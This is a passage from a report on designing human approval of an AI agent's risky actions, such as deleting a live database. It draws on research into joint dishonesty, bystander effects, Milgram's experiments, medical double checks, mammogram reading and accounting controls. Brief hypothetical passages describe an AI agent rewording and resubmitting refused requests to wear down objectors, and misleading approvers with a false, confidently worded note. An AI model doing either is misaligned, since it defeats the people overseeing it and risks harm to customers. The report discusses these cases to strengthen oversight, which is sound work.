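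*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. Joint dishonesty was greater when the financial incentives were high and when no third party suffered. People lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as a task went on. Of the 87,771 decisions, 68,500 come from versions of Weisel and Shalvi's die game, which people usually play for many rounds, so the data are less varied than the total suggests. Still, the increase over time is a reason to avoid keeping the same two approvers together for years. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's results suggest the opposite, since a second person helped only in repeated play. This may be because their bribers had no way to persuade a reluctant partner.

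### Approvers who gain time instead of money

Few people who approve an AI agent's requests will receive a bribe, but most save time by saying yes. Approving a deletion takes a few seconds, while refusing it may mean reading logs and arguing with the engineer who wants the work finished. If two people must agree, one person's refusal can also delay the other. Their interests are then aligned much like those of the two die players, except that the reward is saved time rather than money.

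The comparison applies only to approvers who suspect that something is wrong. The die players knew what they had rolled, and Schikora's officials knew what the favour would cost the public, but an approver often does not know that the database is live. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often two people will overlook a harmful request, but more about what happens after one of them has noticed a problem and the other wants to move on.

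The percentages probably won't carry over to a workplace. All 316 participants in the main experiment were undergraduates, according to *Corrupt Collaboration*, the manuscript version of Weisel and Shalvi's article. Leib and colleagues found more joint dishonesty among younger people, and more in laboratories than in field studies. Professionals also have careers and customers to lose. All this suggests that games with students exaggerate the problem. On the other hand, real approvers know each other far better than strangers in a laboratory do, and they can talk for more than a minute. They are also tempted to save a few minutes on every request, though the temptation is weak each time.

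The comparisons between arrangements are a better guide than the percentages. The company could have both approvers record their decisions before either sees the other's, and treat one refusal as final unless a third person, who gains nothing from the deletion, overturns it. The approvers could still talk afterwards. This would add few missed warnings, since an approver who sees that the database is live can block the deletion without convincing anyone. It would add more false stops, because a colleague could no longer talk an approver out of a mistaken refusal, and the third person would have to review it.

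The rule would also have to cover the AI agent. An agent that can reword and resubmit a refused request has the same extra chances to wear down an objector as the officials in Schikora's experiment had, and it could try hundreds of times a day.

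## Experiments on passing on orders and sharing responsibility

Schikora's officials voted no before they gave way, but overseers can also see that something is wrong and never object. Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes the experiment in which psychologists first measured this kind of silence, by staging a medical emergency.

### How quickly people report a seizure

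Each participant, usually a female student, sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other students she heard were recordings, and one of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he seemed to have one, stammering that he needed help and then choking. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not find out whether anyone else was responding. Darley and Latané timed how long she took to leave the room and tell the assistant at the end of the corridor.

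| Listeners, as far as the participant knew | Participants who reported the seizure before it ended | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column uses the formula for overseers who can each stop a deletion. Darley and Latané used the same formula. By the end of the seizure, about two minutes after it began, having more listeners almost exactly made up for each one's reluctance to help.

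But help took longer to arrive. A victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of getting help within 45 seconds, while a victim with five had no chance. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed there were four others. A slow objection still saves the database if the deletion can't start without explicit approval, but if the deletion is already running, one observer who knows that nobody else is watching may be better than five.

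The percentages come from only 13, 26 and 13 participants, so the near-perfect balance in the last column is partly luck. Even so, the difference between individuals alone and in groups was statistically significant.

Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why people hold back when others could also help. They share the duty to act, they share any blame for not acting, and they can tell themselves that someone else must already be dealing with it. Indifference does not seem to have been a reason. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still deciding whether to help. Participants in groups said the other listeners had not affected what they did, so asking overseers whether they feel less responsible is unlikely to reveal much.

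### Emergencies outside the laboratory

The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted this research. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing, although later work has questioned that account. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* states that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse.

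Street camera recordings are more encouraging than the intercom experiment. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. Even so, most bystanders did nothing; on average, 16 were present and fewer than four stepped in. The recordings can't show whether the same people would have been more likely to step in if they had been the only bystander.

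Much of this reassurance may not carry over to a deletion request. People in the street can see the fight and each other. In the seizure experiment, by contrast, 26 of 65 participants said afterwards that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had suspected a fake. An observer reading an AI agent's tidy request has even less reason to think of it as an emergency. *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* (Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues, 2022) found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to step in when there was danger than when there was none, but that the degree of danger made no difference. If overseers react similarly, a plain alert such as "this will destroy live orders" should help more than a risk score that rises from 6 to 8.

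Colleagues who know each other and have assigned duties may do better than strangers on an intercom, but not always. In 1994, an airborne control crew failed to prevent US fighters from shooting down two American Black Hawk helicopters.

### People who help without pulling the trigger

Someone who passes on an order is one step further from the harm than an observer who could stop it. The earliest evidence about people who pass on orders comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner" whenever he made a mistake. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram (1963) reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* that 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest shock.

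Milgram later ran many variants. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results from his archive, and several are relevant to divided oversight.

| What the participant did | Continued to the highest shock |
|---|---|
| Gave the shocks, hearing the learner's cries from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks with the learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
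| Held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks after two colleagues had refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Chose the strength of the shocks alone, without instructions | 1 of 40 |
| Chose together with two colleagues who always wanted stronger shocks, with the lowest choice counting | 7 of 40 |

Handing the switch to someone else raised the share of participants who continued from 62.5% to 92.5%. They could hear the learner as well as before, so the difference seems to come from having a supporting task instead of the decisive one. The relayer at the software company is in a similar position when turning the observer's warning into a short message, because somebody else makes the decision and the AI agent runs the command.

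The last row describes a veto design, since any of the three could keep the shocks down by naming a low level. Most participants did so at some point, but seven let the shocks reach the maximum, compared with one of the 40 who chose alone. The numbers are small, so the difference might be due to chance, but its direction matches Schikora's results.

Participants were far more likely to stop after seeing two colleagues refuse. This complicates the advice to hide approvers' decisions from each other, because hiding a refusal also hides a good example. In a strict veto design, hiding the refusal does no harm, since it has already stopped the deletion. The company could tell all its approvers about the refusal afterwards, so that they see colleagues saying no without learning how anyone has voted on an open request.

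Milgram's figures need some caution because the experimenter often departed from the script and pressed people harder than the published procedure allowed, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real. Haslam and colleagues found that indirectness still predicted obedience after they controlled for the other differences between variants, but only one variant, with 40 people, tested indirectness.

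In 1974, Kilham and Mann directly compared participants who passed on orders to give shocks with participants who carried them out. According to *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), the 1974 results also suggest that people who pass orders on are more obedient.

### What commanders and intermediaries feel

The person who gives an order might feel the responsibility that the person who follows it has lost. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested this with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, key-presser and victim. Each press of one key gave the victim a real, painful shock and earned the key-presser five cents. In one condition, the key-presser chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and also earned the five cents.

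Participants later rated how responsible they had felt, giving averages of 89% for pressing the key freely, 81.5% for commanding and 41% for pressing it under orders. Commanders ordered shocks on an average of 31.6 of 60 trials, slightly more than the 29.2 on which the same people gave shocks when they could choose freely.

A less direct measure gave a less encouraging result: commanders showed no more sense of agency when they ordered a shock than when they watched someone else choose to give one. Sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of one's actions. Psychologists measure it by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when people feel that they caused the effect. Here a tone sounded shortly after each key press, and participants estimated the delay. Their estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they pressed the key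 freely and 487 when they were under orders. Commanders' estimates averaged 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched.

The 2022 experiments by Caspar and colleagues added an intermediary role. Participants lay in a brain scanner while a camera showed them the victim's hand. Sometimes they decided whether to order a shock, and sometimes they had to pass on the experimenter's order. When the victim received a shock, activity in brain regions associated with empathy was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people who had delivered the shocks themselves in an earlier experiment with the same design.

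The comparison between commanders and intermediaries included 23 people, too few to rule out a modest difference. The people who delivered the shocks were a separate sample, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the samples. Caspar and colleagues also excluded 12 of their 40 participants for giving too few shocks to analyse. These participants were presumably among the most reluctant to hurt anyone.

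The sense of agency also did not differ between commanders and intermediaries in a second experiment, which recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Caspar and colleagues had expected it to be weaker in intermediaries, who had no say in the decision. The result suggests that the relayer isn't the only overseer who may feel detached. An approver who clicks "yes" and leaves the deletion to the AI agent is in a similar position to a commander, and removing the relayer would not bring that approver any closer to the customers who lose their orders.

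One finding is more hopeful for the oversight of machines. Caspar and colleagues measured a brain response to study how people process a victim's pain, and it was stronger when a robot carried out the order than when another person did. They had predicted something like this, reasoning that people can share responsibility more easily with another human than with a machine. But a scalp recording is weak evidence of how an approver would behave, and their robot simply obeyed. People may more readily share responsibility with an AI agent that proposes a deletion and argues for it.

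### Believing that a refusal would change nothing

The person reading Milgram's questions was more distant from the victim than the one at the switch, and may also have thought that refusing would change little, since the other person could carry on. Economists call someone pivotal if the outcome depends on their choice. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested whether people behave worse when they doubt that they are pivotal.

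In an experiment in Bonn, students could take €10 to have a healthy young mouse killed. If they refused, they received nothing and the mouse lived out its natural life of about two years. The choice was real, and the students first watched a video of mice dying by gas. They learned only afterwards that the laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus. Of 124 students who each decided about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each could take €10, but if even one did, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, and every group lost its mice.

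The total loss was due more to the rule than to any change in the students. Even if people in groups had been just as willing to refuse as people deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. For the same reason, an AI agent that needs a yes from only one of eight approvers would be hard to stop, even if all eight felt fully responsible.

The rise from 46.0% to 58.6% is the psychological part, and students' beliefs about what the others would do seem to explain much of it. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that the other seven will all refuse. Refusing then has only a 50% chance of saving the mice, so a student who weighs consequences will give up €10 only if the mice's lives are worth more than €20 to them. At a 10% chance, the mice's lives must be worth more than €100. The students' choices roughly fit this reasoning, and those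 who thought their own choice was unlikely to decide the outcome took the money much more often. Because they stated their beliefs just after choosing, some may have adjusted the belief to excuse the choice.

Most of the students were too optimistic about whether the others would refuse. At the observed refusal rate, the chance that seven people would all refuse was about 0.2%, yet a quarter of the students put it above 35%. Falk and colleagues estimate that if everyone had judged the odds correctly, almost everyone who reasons from consequences would have taken the money. They also estimate that about 14% of people refuse whatever the others do.

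In a second experiment, students chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. The selfish choice was again more common in groups. When students decided a second time, those in groups became more selfish, but those deciding alone did not. When they decided in turn, almost nobody chose the charity after learning that someone before them had already taken the money. Approvers who handle requests every week have far more chances than these students had to learn that their colleagues let them through.

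A veto design removes this excuse, because an approver whose refusal alone can stop the deletion can't say it would have happened anyway. They may still hope the other approver will refuse, as in the volunteer's dilemma, but they know their own refusal will work. An observer in a chain has less reason to expect a warning to work. If they think the relayer passes on half of all warnings and the approver acts on half of those, they will give a warning only a 25% chance of saving the database. By the students' logic, they will then speak up only if they mind the loss more than four times as much as the trouble of giving the warning. Telling observers what happened to their earlier warnings could help, if the approver acted on most of them.

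### Who gets the blame when an AI is involved

The owner becomes involved later, when someone has to answer for the lost orders. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people, who tended to shift responsibility toward the humans working with the AI, although one might expect them to blame the AI.

Participants read about a person who worked with either a colleague or an AI system in a two-member team handling loan applications at a bank. An investigation found the team responsible for an error, but participants did not learn which member had caused it. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (entirely the other member's) to 100 (entirely the person's).

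| Who judged, and what went wrong | Person's share when paired with a colleague | Person's share when paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judging themselves: discrimination, first experiment | 41 | 48 |
| Participants judging themselves: loans that clients couldn't repay | 48 | 59 |
| Participants judging themselves: discrimination, fourth experiment | 45 | 56 |
| Onlookers: discrimination | 55 | 64 |
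| Onlookers: falsified financial records | 51 | about 65 |
| Onlookers: wrong file numbers | 54 | 65 |

The person's share of the responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI than with a colleague, and the gap was no larger for serious errors than for trivial ones. Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is that people think of an AI as having little autonomy because it works within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have decided differently. In their second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect.

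The scale may account for some of the rest. It had only two ends, so every point that participants were unwilling to give the AI had to go to the human. They couldn't blame the company that built the AI, the manager who introduced it or the bank. Someone who thinks that software can't be responsible for anything would have to put the whole burden on the employee, even if they thought the employee had done nothing wrong. The scale forced participants to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, but Baum and colleagues say that responsibility doesn't work that way. The findings suggest that people hold an AI less responsible than a colleague. They are weaker evidence that people hold the human more responsible than they otherwise would.

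All four experiments also used imaginary bank errors and measured what people said. None tested whether a person paired with an AI checks more carefully or stops more bad loans. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance. They suggest studying teams of two people and one AI next, which would be closer to the company's approvers.

Even so, the fourth experiment points to a likely source of conflict. When participants imagined being the employee working with the AI, they assigned themselves 56 points of responsibility, but when they read about an employee called Jo in the same situation, they gave Jo 64. After a real incident, the owner may well accept more blame than if a colleague had made the mistake, while others still think the owner deserves more.

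The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the human closest to it takes the blame, even though they may have had little control over what happened. The system and the organisation behind it suffer relatively little damage. In the bank scenarios, participants gave the employee the larger share in most cases, although nothing suggested that the employee had more control than the AI.

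An owner who can't change the AI agent's access and learns of the deletion only the next morning is a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. So is an approver who gets forty requests an hour with a one-line summary of each. Blaming them is unfair, and it can also harm the company. If the company dismisses the approver and considers the matter closed, the agent keeps its access to the database and the next approver gets the same short summaries.

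### Whether naming an owner makes anyone act

The seizure experiment is the best argument for making one named person responsible. All the participants who thought they alone had heard the victim went for help. But they heard the seizure as it happened and could get up and open the door. Putting an owner's name on a form doesn't alert that person to a problem as it happens or give them an easy way to respond. Imposed accountability also made no significant difference to Mosier's pilots.

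Naming an owner could even make the others less likely to act, because they may leave the alarm to that person. If the owner is asleep when the agent asks to delete the database, an observer who thinks responding is the owner's job has less reason to act, and naming an owner hasn't helped the company. The owner needs a deputy for every hour the agent runs, and alerts have to go directly to whoever is on duty.

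An owner can also weaken an approver's sense of responsibility by telling them what to approve. In the 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, felt responsibility fell most in the person who carried out someone else's decision. An approver is in that position when the owner tells them to "just approve the clean-up". The approver has more reason to feel responsible if the decision is theirs, meaning the owner can set the rules beforehand and overturn an approval but cannot order one.

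## Field studies of double checks in medicine and accounting

Nurses, radiologists and accountants have worked under two-person rules for decades, with patients' lives and large sums of money at stake. Unlike the laboratory experiments, in which participants shared a task for only an hour or two, their records can help show whether a second person is still useful once the rule has become routine.

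### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found only 13 usable studies of whether this works. Of the three they rated as good, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

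The largest trial in the review, covering 129,234 doses on Australian wards for elderly patients, found over a quarter fewer errors with double checks than with single checks (2.12 against 2.98 per 1,000 doses). But the researchers learned of some kinds of error only if staff reported them. Koyama and colleagues put the usual error rate at 20% to 25% of doses, so the trial probably missed most errors. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched patients' records for the errors of nurses who checked alone. That method favours double checking, but the difference was still not significant after the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

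*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) used trained observers rather than self-reports. The observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the records with the children's medication charts.

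| Hospital policy | Doses with a double check | Errors per 100 of these doses | Doses without a complete double check | Errors per 100 of these doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 3,332 | 72 | 231 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 416 | 29 | 1,161 | 37 |

The required checks made no detectable difference to the number of errors or their potential severity. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and most errors carried little risk.

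The hospital's policy required independent checks and explained step by step how to do them. Nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of the 3,563 doses that required one, or 1%, though a count of signatures would have shown excellent compliance. For another 92.5% of the doses, one nurse gave the other some of the details to be checked, such as the name of the drug. Researchers call this a primed check, and the danger is that the second nurse sees what they expect to see.

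The Sydney study therefore tested primed checks and can't show whether independent ones work. It also can't rule out a modest benefit, because only 231 doses lacked a required check and the margin of error runs from about a third lower odds of an error with a check to about a fifth higher. A large benefit is unlikely, though, and the checks were expensive. Each took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, at an estimated total cost to the hospital of about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

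When the second check was optional, doses that received one had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, so the benefit may come from people seeking help when they are unsure. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general. A company could let its approvers consult a colleague when in doubt, but this would do little against a false, confidently worded note from an AI agent, because an approver who believed the note would see no reason to ask.

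### Why nurses rarely check independently

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten the second check. The reasons are mostly practical: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and no colleague free to help. Some nurses also consider the check unnecessary when the risk seems low. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some hospitals, but the review found few evaluations of these measures, and their results were inconsistent.

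Staff who perform a double check may also skip most of its steps. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff completed a median of one of the seven steps. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other step.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied to the review by Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It agreed that good studies are scarce but defended selective use of independent checks. This is reasonable, since a shortage of good studies does not show that the checks have no benefit.

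*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives only weak support for double-checking every drug. Of the units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug, 27% reported at least five errors a year, compared with 71% of those where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs and 38% of those with no second check. If double checks explained these differences, the units with none should have had the highest figure. More likely, the units differed in their patients or in how readily staff reported mistakes.

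### A trial of independent checks

A randomised trial in 2026 tested independent checks directly. In 41 simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs, sometimes checking alone and sometimes independently in pairs. The researchers planted errors for them to find.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
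| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The second check helped overall, but about half as much as it would have if the two nurses' misses had been independent. In that case, two nurses who each caught 66.3% of errors would together have caught about 89%. The pairs in the Berlin experiment of 2016 achieved about the same fraction of the possible gain.

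Only the experienced nurses showed the benefit. Among the less experienced, the drop from 73% to 67% could be due to chance, but they did show signs of loafing, catching 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The groups were small, so another trial should confirm the difference by experience before any employer uses it to decide who may work in pairs.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. This seems to refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs caught more errors. Her case is stronger on time and practicality. An independent check added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly said it wasn't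 feasible on a busy ward.

Westbrook also cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the unit saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring about everyday mistakes, but a study of that size could easily miss a change in the rate of very rare, fatal ones. A British team has listed a feasibility study of reducing routine double checks in the ISRCTN trial registry, which is meant to lead to a larger, full randomised trial.

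A software company has an advantage over these hospitals, because its approval system can enforce independent checks without anyone having to find a colleague in a crowded room.

### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Breast screening provides better evidence for adding a second human. In most European programmes, two radiologists or other trained readers examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In the United States, usually only one reader does this.

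In 2018, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year's screening of 805,206 women at 33 English centres. First and second readers together found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader spotted. The second reading added almost 10% to what the first reader found, or one more cancer for about every 1,300 women. These extra cancers tended to be smaller and less advanced, so some would have done less harm if missed, while others may have been easier to treat because the second reader found them early.

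Adding a second reader did not increase false alarms overall, because of how the centres settled disagreements. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, and recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%. Instead, a third reader or a panel arbitrated when the two disagreed, and the final rate was 4.08%. Compared with the first reader alone, the programme found more cancers and recalled over 5,000 fewer women. These figures don't include any cancers that the arbitrators wrongly dismissed, because those would have come to light only later.

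Arbitration gives the same result as the majority vote of three in the earlier arithmetic, but the third person reviews only the requests on which the first two disagree. In the running example, two approvers with independent errors would disagree on about 96 of 1,000 requests, so the company would pay little more than it would for two approvers.

English centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues compared these practices in 2022, using data on 1.1 million women from 43 centres. Second readers who could see that the first had recalled a woman were more likely to recall her too. When second readers could not see the first decision, the odds of recall were about 8% lower overall, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Cases also skip arbitration when the readers agree, so a second reader who copies the first removes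 the step that prevents false alarms.

The centres had chosen their own practices, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The effect was also fairly small, perhaps because even an unblinded reader examines the same image as the first reader rather than a description of it. A primed nurse may repeat less of the original work, and an approver who reads only an AI agent's note repeats none of it.

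### Replacing the second radiologist with AI

Trials that replace one of the two radiologists with AI also measure what the second person contributes. In Stockholm, Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Any of the three could flag a mammogram, and radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided whom to recall. The results, published in 2023, show how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

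| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Adding the second radiologist to a team of one radiologist and the AI raised the number of cancers detected by 8, while adding the AI to two radiologists raised it by 19. This is probably because the AI and the radiologists miss different cancers, whereas two people with similar training miss more of the same ones.

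The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, an AI system scored the mammograms, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could also see the AI's assessment. They did 44% less reading than radiologists in the standard group and found 338 cancers, compared with 262.

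The final results were published in early 2026. Cancers found between screenings, including those that screening had missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the new arrangement had not made such cancers much more common. Most women therefore did not need a second human reader when the first had AI support. The trial can't show what would have happened with one radiologist and no AI.

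AI suggestions can also sway a reader's judgment. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These radiologists saw the suggestion before giving their rating, whereas in Stockholm the AI gave its opinion separately, as another reader. If a company uses an AI system to check an AI agent's requests, its approvers should probably record their own view before they see the system's.

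### Segregation of duties in company accounts

Companies are unlikely to let researchers randomly assign which clerks may approve, pay and record the same invoice, so research on segregation of duties relies heavily on company disclosures. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American listed companies have had to report material weaknesses, which are flaws in their controls serious enough to let a significant misstatement through. Ge and McVay examined the disclosures of 261 companies in 2005 and found that poor segregation of duties was a common problem. Weak controls were usually associated with too few resources for accounting.

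Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues reported in 2008 that companies with weak controls had less reliable accruals, the income and costs that accountants record before cash changes hands. The errors ran in both directions, which suggests honest mistakes more than attempts to inflate profits. Accruals became more reliable at companies whose auditors confirmed that the weaknesses had been fixed. This is some of the better evidence that controls matter because it follows the same companies over time, but companies that repair their controls often hire better accountants too, which could also explain the improvement.

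The link with fraud is less specific. Donelson and colleagues found in 2017 that companies that disclosed material weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud by managers revealed later. The association came mainly from company-wide weaknesses rather than those in a single process. Segregation of duties often governs a single process, such as paying suppliers, and a chief executive who wants to falsify the accounts can order several people to cooperate. None of these studies isolates the effect of poor segregation of duties from that of the other weaknesses that tend to accompany it.

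### Why frauds by several people look so large

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median loss divided by number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $55,000 |
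| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $108,000 or less |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass controls by working together. Its figures leave out every fraud that segregation of duties prevented, so they can't show that segregation fails against the frauds that matter most.

Separating duties can reduce total fraud losses yet appear harmful to someone who looks only at the frauds that still occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of companies that don't separate duties suffers 100 frauds by individuals, each costing $50,000, and 20 by groups, each costing $300,000. The total loss is $11 million. The companies then separate duties, which stops 80 of the individual frauds but none of the group frauds, and the total loss falls to $7 million. But groups now commit half of the frauds instead of a sixth, and the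 average loss per fraud rises from about $92,000 to $175,000.

The size of a fraud may also determine how many people take part. Three people who share the proceeds need a bigger fraud to make the risk worthwhile. With two people, the median loss per person is hardly higher than for someone acting alone. Some large schemes are too complicated for one person. ACFE also asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated in the period, so small frauds are underrepresented, whether one person or several committed them.

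Many accomplices work outside the organization, so dividing duties among its employees does not constrain them. Other employees made up 48% of accomplices, and most of the rest were suppliers or customers. Median losses were $372,000 when customers took part, $240,000 when suppliers did, and $200,000 when other employees did. Having different clerks handle invoices and payments does little to stop a purchasing manager and a supplier from agreeing to inflate the price before the invoice arrives.

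The same survey can't show that segregation works either. It covers only organisations that suffered a fraud, so it can't show how often fraud occurs with and without a control. ACFE compares losses among victims with and without 18 controls, but segregation of duties isn't one of them. Surprise audits are included, and organisations that used them had median losses 50% lower, though those organisations probably differ in other ways.

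When ACFE asked examiners for the main weakness behind each fraud, 33% named a lack of internal controls, 19% named someone overriding existing controls, and only 4% named a lack of independent checks or audits. These are the examiners' judgements after the event. The figure for overrides supports the earlier advice that the owner of an AI agent should not be able to order an approval.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. The company with the database should therefore make it easy for anyone who sees an odd request to report it, including people with no formal oversight role.

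### How overseers of AI agents compare

The second person has the clearest record in breast screening, and the conditions of the work probably explain much of this.

| | Medication checks | Mammogram readings | Accounting controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Rare in practice, even where policy demands it | Each reader examines the image, often without seeing the other's decision | Different people hold different records, but may know each other well |
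| Feedback | Nurses may never learn of an error | Further tests settle most recalls, and missed cancers often appear later | Reconciliation finds some errors quickly, but a typical fraud lasts a year |
| Number of cases | Many each day, between other tasks | Thousands a year for each reader | Many transactions, very few known frauds |
| Right answer | Usually clear from the prescription | Clear after a biopsy or enough time | Clear for a sum of money, less so for an estimate or a motive |

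A clear right answer is evidently not enough for a double check to work. Nurses can compare most doses with a written prescription, but their required checks made no measurable difference. Whether the checkers work independently seems to matter more, though this comparison can't prove it because the fields differ in many other ways. For example, radiologists can read mammograms in uninterrupted sessions.

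Two people who approve an AI agent's requests start out in much the same position as the Sydney nurses. If both read the agent's note before looking at the database, the note primes them. The company can correct this by showing them the database's own log before the note.

Approvers are more likely to learn about their wrong approvals than their wrong refusals. A wrongly approved deletion comes to light as soon as customers complain, much sooner than a missed cancer, but a wrongly refused one may never be discovered because the database stays where it is. Radiologists learn about their false alarms because every recalled woman has further tests. To give approvers the same information, the company would have to investigate a sample of the requests they refused.

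Approvers may also see too few harmful requests to learn from them. Breast screening in England finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the 10 harmful requests per 1,000 in the running example. But each mammogram reader there must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, which would include more than 40 cancers. An approver who handles 50 requests a month would see about six harmful ones a year and might not recognise all of them. Planted requests can make up the difference, much as mammogram readers in Britain regularly practise on test sets with known answers.

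Whether the right answer is clear depends on the action the agent proposes. A log can show whether a database took an order two minutes ago, but no comparable record can settle whether 3,000 lines of new code are safe, so two approvers who disagree about the code may have no test that shows who is right. Arbitration can still produce a decision, but the approvers will learn much less from it than radiologists learn from a biopsy.

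## Five control failures in organisations

Approvers who rarely see a harmful request learn little from their own work, so organisations also study disasters elsewhere. In each of the five cases below, an official inquiry or a court established who knew what before the harm happened. Barings and Uber lacked a second person where one might have helped. Société Générale, the US Air Force and Citibank had several people involved, but none of them prevented the harm.

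### Barings: one man on both sides of the check

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after one employee in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost more than £800 million. He was betting on Japanese share prices through futures, contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. The British government announced an inquiry the day after administrators took over, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), and the findings came out in July.

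In most banks, traders make deals, and separate settlement staff confirm each deal with the other party, pay for it and record it. The settlement staff can see what a trader has done without relying on the trader's word. Leeson ran both trading and settlement. Ethical Systems' *Case Study* explains that he could settle and account for his own trades, which let him report a profit while hiding a loss.

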